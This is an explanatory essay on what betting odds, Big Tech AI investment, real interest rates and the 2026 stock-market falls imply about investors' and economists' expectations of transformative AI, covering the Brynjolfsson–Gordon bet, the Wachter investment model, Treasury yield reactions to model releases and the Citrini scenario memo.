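The bet is insurance for the worker. It loses 16 cents on average if the chance is 4%, but home insurance also loses money on average, and people buy it because it pays out when they most need the money. An engineer at an AI company, whose salary and shares would both rise in a boom, has a better reason to bet against one.

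No bookmaker offers this policy. Shares in AI companies are the nearest substitute, but a poor one, because competition could keep profits low while output soared, or governments could tax the profits heavily. The worker might also need less insurance than the table suggests, since a very rich economy could afford generous public payments and many goods might become cheaper.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

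If a 10% chance can justify a bet, a large enough prize might seem to justify a bet however small the chance. With a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and odds of a trillion to 1, the expected gain on a $1 bet is $999. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet, promises an astronomical reward in return, and promises even more if the victim doubts the offer.

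The Kelly rule blocks the simplest version, because the share of wealth it recommends staking is always smaller than the probability of winning. With a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, a person with $100,000 should stake less than a hundredth of a cent, however large the payoff.

That doesn't help when the prize is something like lives saved, where the millionth life matters as much as the first. One possible answer is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, but then above some point saving another million people counts for almost nothing. Another is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But a driver who ignored every risk below one in a million might never wear a seat belt, because the risk on a single short trip is lower than that, even though the risk over a lifetime of driving is higher.

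A more practical reply is that people usually make such tiny probabilities up. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the expected value differs a thousandfold between them. People can often imagine just as easily that the same action would prevent the reward. A promise should also become less believable if it grows whenever someone doubts it.

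The main forecasts about AI and growth don't depend on one-in-a-billion chances. The AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress an average chance of 16%, and a quarter of them thought rapid progress would bring at least a 10% chance of growth of about 16% a year or more in the late 2040s. Multiplying the 16% chance by the 10% chance gives about 1.6%. At that probability, the 20-to-1 bet loses money on average, and a customer would need odds of about 62 to 1 to break even. Ordinary expected-value arithmetic is enough to judge bets on forecasts in this range, but it isn't enough to justify large sacrifices for a one-in-a-billion chance.

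### Gordon against Brynjolfsson

Two prominent economists, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern, have made a public bet on American productivity. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by a business partner of one of them, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins otherwise.

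The stakes are $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet". With so little money involved, neither man has to consider what a dollar will be worth in 2029, so the bet is a fairly clean sign of what they believe.

Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60%. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks, and he doubts AI can automate enough tasks to do much better. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, but only after a delay while firms reorganised, during which productivity could fall.

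Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives average productivity growth of 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. For Gordon to win, growth would have to average less than about 0.8% a year over the remaining three and a quarter years. Even if it immediately fell back to its 2010s rate of 1.1%, the average for the decade would be 1.9%.

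That lead isn't completely safe, because productivity growth is hard to predict. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* compares growth in each five-year period with growth in the next, and finds an average difference of 0.86 percentage points. Gordon needs growth to fall by about 1.5 points to win. If the differences follow a bell curve, a fall that large has roughly an 8% chance, and somewhat more over a shorter period. On Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning, which now looks low.

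The latest productivity data could also be revised. Productivity rose at an annualized 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace since 2020, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%. Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity rose 2.7% in 2025, while the bureau's figure for private business outside farming is 2.2%. He took the data as a sign that earlier investment was starting to raise productivity, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

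A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence of transformative change. The 1.8% threshold is below the 2.2% average since 1947, so he can win if productivity growth returns to normal. The terms also don't mention AI, so productivity gains would count in full even if they came from firms buying more equipment or reorganising during the pandemic. Daniel Rock, who works with Brynjolfsson and expects him to win, thinks AI's effect on today's figures comes mostly from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up. If so, Gordon could lose the bet even if he is right about chatbots.

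### What companies' spending implies

Companies have staked far more than $400. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) calls the spending by AI firms, their investors and the US government a "Big Bet on AI Productivity".

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to work out what companies must believe to spend so much. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. They find that combined capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. No company has given a formal figure for 2027, so the Wachters estimate $1,090 billion from signed contracts, leases and recent trends.

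Their method, called revealed preference, infers people's beliefs from what they do. In their model, the AI sector's output is

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

where *z* is the sector's productivity and *K* is its capital, such as chips and data centres. A sensible company keeps adding capital until the last dollar only just covers its cost. AI equipment loses about 25% of its value each year and investors in AI require a return of about 15%, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. If productivity doubles, a company can install twice as much capital before the return on the last dollar falls to 40 cents. A company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore think that productivity is 2.7 times as high.

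The figure of 2.7 comes from the spending totals. If $155 billion a year just replaced worn-out equipment before the boom, and a quarter of the equipment wore out each year, the companies had $620 billion of it. The planned spending for 2024 to 2027 then divides up as follows:

| Use of the money | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Replacing one year's wear on the original equipment | 155 |
| Expanding the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion | 1,047 |
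| Replacing three years' wear on the larger stock | 1,250 |
| Total | 2,452 |

The larger stock must be 2.7 times the original for the total to be correct. More than half of the money goes to replacing equipment that wears out.

This productivity boom applies only to the AI sector, which accounted for about 3% of US output beforehand. Making that sector 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares the yearly effect with that of the 1990s computer boom.

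### Where the 58 points come from

Wachter and Wachter then ask what happens if the AI sector has more booms of the same size, each multiplying its productivity by 2.7. They assume a 50% chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
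| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 percentage points for the singularity scenario, while its abstract, results and conclusion all give 58. The higher figure is correct. The model holds the rest of the economy at its original size, about 97% of the starting total. If that is 61.3% of the new total, the economy must be about 58% larger. With growth of 40%, AI's share would be only 31%, rather than 38.7%. Jessica Wachter also said "over 50" on the call in June.

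Only the bottom of the range, about five points of growth if the companies are right, comes from the investment data. The rest comes from assumed 50% chances of a boom, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether one will happen, not because evidence points to 50%. The average across the three scenarios is about 26% of extra GDP, but it would be about 8.5% with a 10% chance of a boom in each year. It is therefore misleading to say that AI spending implies up to 58 points of growth.

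The model's long-run growth rate of about 7% a year has an even weaker basis. Wachter and Wachter derive it from the stock market, where dividends are about 1% of share prices. If investors require a real return of 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. In the model, all of that growth comes from future AI booms, each year having a 4% chance of one. But the dividend figure leaves out share buybacks, which many companies use to return cash to investors. If buybacks raised the total payout to 2.5% of share prices, the implied growth rate would fall to 5.5%.

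The factor of 2.7 also depends on inputs that could easily be different. Wachter and Wachter themselves calculated the effects of longer-lasting equipment and later spending, and the table's other alternatives apply their method to different inputs.

| Assumption | Implied rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 times |
| Count only spending up to 2025 | 1.4 times |
| Spending in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4 times |
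| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 times |
| Investors' required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 times |
| Most of the expansion comes late in the period | 3.4 to 5.0 times |

Much of the implied boom therefore comes from spending that was still a forecast in June 2026. The required return matters because companies also build more when capital is cheaper. If investors' enthusiasm lowered the cost of capital, the model would count some of the resulting investment as evidence of higher productivity.

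### Whether the companies are right

When an audience member on the June call asked whether the model assumes that the investments are rational, Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. She defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years. That is true, but the argument is partly circular, because companies that invest badly tend not to stay among the largest.

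By the model's rough estimate, for the investment to pay off, the additional $1,047 billion of equipment has to earn 40 cents per dollar each year, or about $420 billion, after wages and other running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion of annualized revenue in July 2026, before costs. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because the five companies also earn money from AI through advertising, cloud services and their own products, but the gap shows how much future growth the companies are counting on.

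In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter list several ways the companies could be wrong. They might all be too optimistic, as the builders of fibre-optic networks were in the late 1990s. They might have chosen the wrong technology. Or each company's spending might make sense given what the others spend, even though the total is too high. In all these cases, 2.7 would be an upper bound on the true gain.

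The last possibility is the most troublesome for the method because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Suppose a company's existing business is worth $3 trillion, and it will lose $1 trillion of that if its rivals' AI succeeds and it has none of its own. Spending $200 billion on AI to prevent the loss is worthwhile if the loss is more than 20% likely. Five companies in this position would together spend $1 trillion, even if AI added nothing to their combined profits and only moved customers from one to another. Like the worker who bets on AI, they would be buying insurance against losing income they already have.

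Companies may also overestimate their share of the winnings. If one company will win a prize worth $1 trillion, and each of five companies thinks it has a 40% chance, each is willing to spend up to $400 billion. Together they might spend $2 trillion, twice what the prize is worth. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that races of this kind can produce too much investment.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle, so they conclude that it is high even for individual companies. This doesn't answer the objection, because the overall figure of 2.7 is a weighted average of the five separate figures, and splitting it up could not have eliminated the high implied rises. The calculation also doesn't show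 whether a company expects its return to come from new output or from its rivals' customers.

Fear of falling behind is still some evidence about AI, because a company wouldn't pay to protect itself from its rivals' AI if it thought the technology was useless. The spending is better evidence that executives expect AI to be commercially important than that they expect it to raise economic growth.

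A company may also take a bad bet if others share the losses. At a 4% chance, the 20-to-1 bet loses an average of 16 cents per dollar. If lenders or taxpayers cover half of any loss, the company gains an average of 32 cents. Another audience member asked whether the companies might be relying on a government rescue. Jessica Wachter said that the model leaves this out and that she would oppose a rescue. Bloom gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, a supplier that shares the risk by investing $100 billion in OpenAI, which pays Nvidia $100 billion for chips.

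It can also be reasonable to start a bet that looks bad as a whole if the bettor may be able to stop partway. Suppose the 4% chance will soon become clearer, with a 20% probability of rising to 18% and an 80% probability of falling to 0.5%. A bettor who can pay 10 cents now, and the other 90 cents only if the chance rises, gains 48 cents on average instead of losing 16.

AI companies have some of this freedom, because chips wear out within a few years and the companies don't have to replace them. But they are giving up part of it by signing long contracts. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

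## What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Technology companies' spending mainly reflects the beliefs of people who sell AI, but government bonds may reflect what other investors believe, since the buyers include pension funds, insurers and savers with no particular stake in the technology. A bond's real yield is the yearly return, after inflation, that a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it. In standard theory, long-term real yields should be unusually high if investors expect either an enormous boom or human extinction.

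### Why the prospect of wealth or death raises interest rates

A medical student who expects a doctor's salary has good reason to borrow rather than save, because an extra dollar is worth more to the student now than it will be in ten years. A whole country can't do the same, because every loan needs a lender. If everyone expected to be much richer in ten years, most people would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so the interest rate would rise until enough of them decided to lend instead.

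Expecting to die has the same effect. A person with a year to live might still save for their children, but nobody has a reason to save for a date by which everyone will be dead.

The standard formula for the real interest rate *r* puts these motives together:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and σ² is the variance of that growth. Risk aversion is γ, and when γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The last term lowers the rate because people who are unsure about the future save more in case it goes badly.

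With a risk aversion of 1, impatience of 1% and certain growth of 2%, the formula gives a real rate of 3%. Now give investors a 10% chance that growth will be 10% instead. Expected growth becomes

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.8%

which is 0.8 points higher. The new uncertainty takes a little of this back. The variance is 0.90 × 0.10 × (8%)², and half of that is about 0.03 points, so the interest rate rises by 0.77 points.

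That is the effect on a one-year loan. The effect on a longer bond is smaller, even if the faster growth lasts for the bond's whole life.

| Length of bond | Rise in yield from a 10% chance of 10% growth | Rise in yield from a 10% chance of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.77 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 years | 0.57 points | 0.99 points |
| 30 years | 0.32 points | 0.35 points |

The bond pays the same amount whatever happens. After a huge boom, that payment would be worth almost nothing to the buyer, but its value can't fall below zero. A 10% chance of a boom can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 10%, however large the boom. Over 30 years, a 10% lower price raises the yield by only 0.35 percentage points. The same limit applies to a 10% chance of extinction.

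### The argument that markets do not expect transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this theory to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. The argument has five premises:

1. AI that does what people want would cause explosive growth, and expecting that growth would raise real interest rates.
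2. AI that escapes human control could cause extinction, and expecting that would raise them too.
3. In the past, high real rates and high growth have gone together.
4. Putting specialists' forecasts of AI into the standard formula gives much higher rates than the actual ones.
5. Financial markets are usually good at using information.

If all five premises are true, transformative AI is probably more than 30 years away. Anyone who thinks it will come sooner has to reject the fifth and say that markets are badly wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought markets were "decisively" rejecting timelines of ten years or less.

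The first two premises together explain why the analysis uses interest rates instead of share prices. Hope of a boom might raise share prices and fear of extinction might lower them, but both should raise interest rates.

A longer paper from later that year, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), lists exceptions to the first premise. People might care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, so a boom that lifted everyone equally would give them no reason to save less. New products could also keep an extra dollar valuable. Someone who expects to be able to buy thirty more years of healthy life in 2045 has a good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". None of this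 affects the second premise, because people can't use new products after they die.

To test the third premise, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show real yields directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The British series is the longest, but it starts in 1985 and so covers fewer than four separate ten-year periods. Forecasts from 89 countries provide better evidence. Real rates tended to rise when professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts. Earlier research found a weak or even negative link, but much of it used short-term rates. Central banks raise those to slow the economy, so high short-term rates can come before low growth. Even the better data cover only ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has seen how bonds behave before growth of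 30%.

The fourth premise depends on which forecasts are used. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) includes a case equivalent to the growth part of the argument, in which AI raises productivity growth to 30% a year. The 30-year real interest rate in this case is 7.2% with forecasts based on those of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and 5.7% with forecasts from Metaculus, compared with about 3% without any prospect of transformative AI. The one-year rate hardly changes, because few of the forecasters expected the boom within a year.

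As for the fifth premise, a person who was sure of a boom could borrow for 30 years at today's rates and easily repay the loan from a much larger income. If enough people did this, rates would rise. But the profit would arrive when an extra dollar mattered least to them, and nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. Traders therefore have only a weak incentive to correct rates that are too low, unless they expect other investors to change their minds well before the boom or extinction.

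The conclusion has become more modest over time. The 2023 essay drew a conclusion about AI timelines, while the paper later that year recommended monitoring real rates to forecast them. In March 2026, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that interest rates mainly rule out extreme growth in the near future. The June 2026 version of the research still finds that real rates and growth rise together across countries, but it also shows that AI could lower rates by making the future more uncertain.

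### Where real yields stand and what else moves them

Real yields have risen a good deal since the argument first appeared. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the US 30-year real rate as 1.6% in May 2023. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) puts it at about 2.95% in late September 2026. The ten-year real yield was also 2.95% in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026).

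*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* treated the low interest rates of 2023 as evidence against AGI within 20 years. It called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with that forecast, although a boom that far away should barely affect the rate on a one-year loan. The 30-year rate, then 1.6%, was better evidence. But anyone who found it persuasive should count a later rise of 1.35 points as some evidence for AGI, unless something else explains the rise.

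Other factors could also push up yields. War in the Middle East began at the end of February 2026, and PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026) finds that the ten-year Treasury yield then rose by 0.51 percentage points in three months. PIMCO attributes 0.38 points of that to changed expectations of short-term interest rates, and the rest to the extra return investors wanted for tying up their money. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from real yields rather than expected inflation.

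AI can raise interest rates even if no one expects transformative growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that this was one reason 30-year Treasury yields rose in May to their highest level since 2007. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (2026), De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls expect the borrowing to be large and persistent. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the effect is weakening as investors come to see the companies' bonds as less like Treasuries.

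Investors may also worry about the US government's finances. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that investors pay less for the safety of Treasuries than they once did, so part of the yield now compensates them for risk.

Over longer periods, saving and investment can move real interest rates much more than they have moved since 2023. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) attributes a fall of about five percentage points in rich countries' real rates over half a century to changes in the demand for capital and, especially, its supply.

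### How bonds move when new AI models come out

The level of a yield reflects all these influences at once, but a change over a few weeks is easier to connect to AI if it recurs around many pieces of AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

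Treasury yields fell around these releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real yields also fell. The declines typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get to test a model early.

A bond's price rises when its yield falls. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $74.41 at a yield of 3% and $75.14 at a yield of 2.9%. Investors were therefore willing to pay about 1% more for a safe future payment, whereas the simple theory implies that good news about growth should make them pay less.

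Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be a coincidence. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a movement at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

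They also used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The site's median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table's p-values are adjusted for the many different bonds they tested.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
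| All 30, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The evidence that yields fell is fairly good for the shorter period but weak for the longer one, and it comes almost entirely from the releases with good news. A third test, which compared the size of the changes, found that yields over the shorter period fell most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most (p = 0.003). Over the longer period, this pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

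GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could have moved bond yields by itself. But yields still fell around good-news releases when any one, two or three releases were left out, although some of these omissions made the result statistically insignificant. Long-term yields also fell more around good-news releases than around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or large technology conferences.

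Yields fell on good news but did not clearly rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and still by 0.5 points around the others.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how the 30-year Treasury yield moved around the releases of 24 closed AI models and 23 open ones, whose weights are published so that anyone can run them on their own computers. The yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

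If investors were reacting to AI progress in general, the two kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction. Björkegren checked whether open models had a different effect because they were usually less capable, but neither a model's test performance nor changes in the Metaculus forecast explained the pattern. Open models may encourage many more firms to invest and borrow, or the pattern may be due to chance. There were so many releases in about three years that the average trading day falls within roughly two of his six-week windows, which makes it hard to separate the effects of overlapping releases.

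### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

The simplest explanation for the fall in yields is that investors came to expect less growth. Marginal Revolution's post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the paper's first version with the word "No". The current version finds a similar fall in yields but concludes that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. The right conclusion depends on why yields fell.

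If lower expected growth explained the fall in yields, the average release would have to reduce expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming a risk aversion of 2. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, enough to eliminate most ordinary growth. It would also be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth mainly when AI improved faster than expected.

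**Less fear or hope of extreme outcomes.** The falls could also mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of extinction, or of a world so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points, for a total of 2.9 points. To fall that far, the estimate must have started at 2.9% a year or more. Few investors can have believed that, since it implies at least a 59% chance of an extreme outcome over 30 years.

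This can't be the whole explanation. A smaller chance of such a world should raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries by the same percentage, because both would become worthless in it. But long-dated ordinary bonds rose more than inflation-linked ones.

The formula uses the consumption growth of the people whose trades set bond prices, which can differ from GDP growth. If AI enriches shareholders but threatens other savers' wages, those savers will want more safe assets, which lowers interest rates. For example, savers with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1 who expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year will accept a real interest rate of zero, however fast the economy grows. In a related model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, wealthy households gain from AI and save much of the gain, which also lowers rates.

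**Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth improves the government's finances. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would do the opposite, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

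They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. A 0.1-point fall in yields would then require only about 0.014 points of extra growth, or 0.4 points over 30 releases. This change in expectations is much more believable than those the first two explanations require, and it is in the direction one would expect from good news.

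However, the evidence for this explanation is mixed. If Treasuries had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around good-news releases, which safer government debt doesn't directly explain. Kung and colleagues add that Congress might give the extra revenue away, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

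All four explanations must fit the change in yields over the whole period. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, yet the 30-year real yield was higher in 2026 than in 2023. Either other forces pushed yields up by more than AI releases pushed them down, or yields eventually recovered much of each fall. Temporary falls would be weaker evidence of investors' long-term beliefs.

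### Two models from the same economist

Caleb Maresca has built one model in which expecting transformative AI raises interest rates dramatically and another in which it lowers them.

In the first, AI takes over all jobs on the day it arrives, and each household controls a share of the AI labour that depends on how much capital it owns that day. Households therefore try to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds don't count towards the share, so a borrower has to offer a very high rate to get anyone to hold them. Maresca finds that the one-year real rate rises from about 3% to between 10% and 16%.

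Unlike the medical student, these households save more because of AI, so the high interest rates have a different cause. Every household starts with the same wealth and saves the same amount, so saving puts none of them ahead of the others. They save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The second model allows for differences between households. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Shareholders become richer, while people who live on wages pay high prices for safe assets.

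| | First model (2025) | Second model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Identical | Different |
| Growth after AI arrives | 30% (productivity) | 11% (economy) |
| Safe interest rate | 10% to 16% for one year | Near zero |
| What people want most | Capital, to control AI labour | Safe assets |

The fall in yields around AI releases fits the second model, Maresca's, better. But Maresca published it after the first results on those releases had appeared, so the fall is not an independent test of it. The effect of AI on interest rates evidently depends on who expects to own the AI, and bond yields can't show that.

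### How much a bond yield can reveal

Bond yields are good evidence that investors as a group are not confident that AI will soon make them enormously richer. If they gave a 90% chance to explosive growth starting soon, and expected to share in it, the 30-year real yield would be up to 7.7 percentage points higher than normal, or around 10%. The actual yield is about 3%. Investors might still be confident that AI will enrich other people.

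Yields are much weaker evidence about smaller probabilities. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and ordinary news can move yields by nearly that much in days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. Nobody knows the normal level of yields precisely enough to detect such a small difference. In the formula, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 raises the real rate from 3% to about 5%, even if investors' expectations stay the same.

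Yields have risen 1.35 points since May 2023. If hopes or fears about AI caused the whole rise, the chance investors give to an extreme outcome within 30 years has risen to at least one in three. If war, corporate borrowing and government debt caused it instead, that chance hasn't changed. The yields alone are consistent with both explanations.

Interest rates are no better for detecting a moderate boom. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth if it happened. With a risk aversion of 1, bond investors who agreed with them would demand interest rates only about 0.14 percentage points higher. Halperin said in March that even if investors expected 5% growth, that would be hard to read from interest rates.

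A 30-year bond bought today matures in 2056, so its yield doesn't measure what investors expect of growth after that. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100. A bond investor could accept that estimate without asking for a higher yield if most of the probability fell after 2060.

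## Investor anxiety and the market falls of 2026

Share prices depend directly on who will profit from AI, which bond yields can't show. In 2026, American investors twice sold shares heavily over worries about AI. On 23 February, several companies that investors feared AI would undercut lost between 5% and 13% of their value. Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by 11.6%.

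Investors can sell for several reasons, and it is hard to tell which one applies from a fall in price alone. Some commentators nevertheless described each fall as a panic.

### Four reasons for a lower price

Suppose a share will be worth either $150 or $50 next year, with equal probability. Its expected value is $100, but most investors dislike risk, so they might pay only $90. This risk aversion explains why the price is below $100, but not why it would change from one day to the next.

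Now suppose the price falls to $81. Investors may have changed their estimate of the odds, or they may have become anxious and demanded a bigger discount for the same risk.

| | Chance of $150 | Expected value | Discount for risk | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 50% | $100 | 10% | $90 |
| Worse odds | 40% | $90 | 10% | $81 |
| More anxiety | 50% | $100 | 19% | $81 |

Investors can also sell because others are selling. Someone who still thinks the share is worth $90 may accept $85 today if they expect it to cost $81 tomorrow. A fund that borrowed to buy shares may have to sell, because its lenders want money back when prices fall.

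Anxiety can be rational. A programmer who fears losing their job has good reason to hold fewer risky shares, even if their view of those shares hasn't changed. Anxiety becomes irrational when it is out of proportion to what the investor could lose.

### Too little from AI, or too much

Investors had two opposite fears in 2026. One was that AI would earn too little to repay what companies had spent on it, which would hurt chipmakers, data-centre owners and their lenders. The other was that AI would work so well that it destroyed other companies' businesses and their workers' jobs. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), a report on one day's trading, describes both. Investors were selling shares in software companies that AI might replace, and worried that Alphabet and Amazon would never recover the cost of their chips.

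Share prices can consistently reflect both the fear that AI will fail and the fear that it will succeed. Suppose a chipmaker's shares would be worth $150 each if AI succeeds and $50 if it fails, while a software company's would be worth the reverse. If the chance of success is 50%, shares in both companies have an expected value of $100, but the chipmaker's shareholders have reason to fear that AI will fail, and the software company's that it will succeed.

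If the chance rises to 60%, the chipmaker's expected value rises to $110 and the software company's falls to $90. A change in the odds for AI should therefore move the two share prices in opposite directions. If both fall, investors have probably become more anxious or started to worry about something that would hurt both companies, such as a recession.

### The memo from June 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, combines the second fear with a recession. Citrini published it on Sunday 22 February as an imaginary memo from June 2028, in which unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Citrini called the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and gave it no probability.

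In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut their own costs in the same way. One typical company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs still fall, so a weak economy doesn't slow AI purchases. Citrini argues that the process has "no natural brake".

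AI also removes the need for many middlemen. Software agents ruin DoorDash by comparing every delivery service, and hurt American Express by avoiding card fees. The trouble then spreads to finance as software companies default on private loans, many of which turn out to be held by life insurers. By mid-2028, investors doubt whether well-paid borrowers can keep paying their share of $13 trillion in mortgages.

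### Whether the memo moved the market

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on Monday 23 February, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 821 points, or 1.7%. In the financial newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas attributes the Dow's entire fall to the memo and says 16 million people had read it on X.

But the Supreme Court had also struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he announced a replacement tariff of 15% on imports. Zahn (2026), in *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs*, describes the tariff news as the main story of the day. Choe's report mentions both tariffs and AI but not Citrini. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, reports a third influence, new programming abilities that Anthropic was advertising for Claude Code, and says the memo then added to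 investors' fears.

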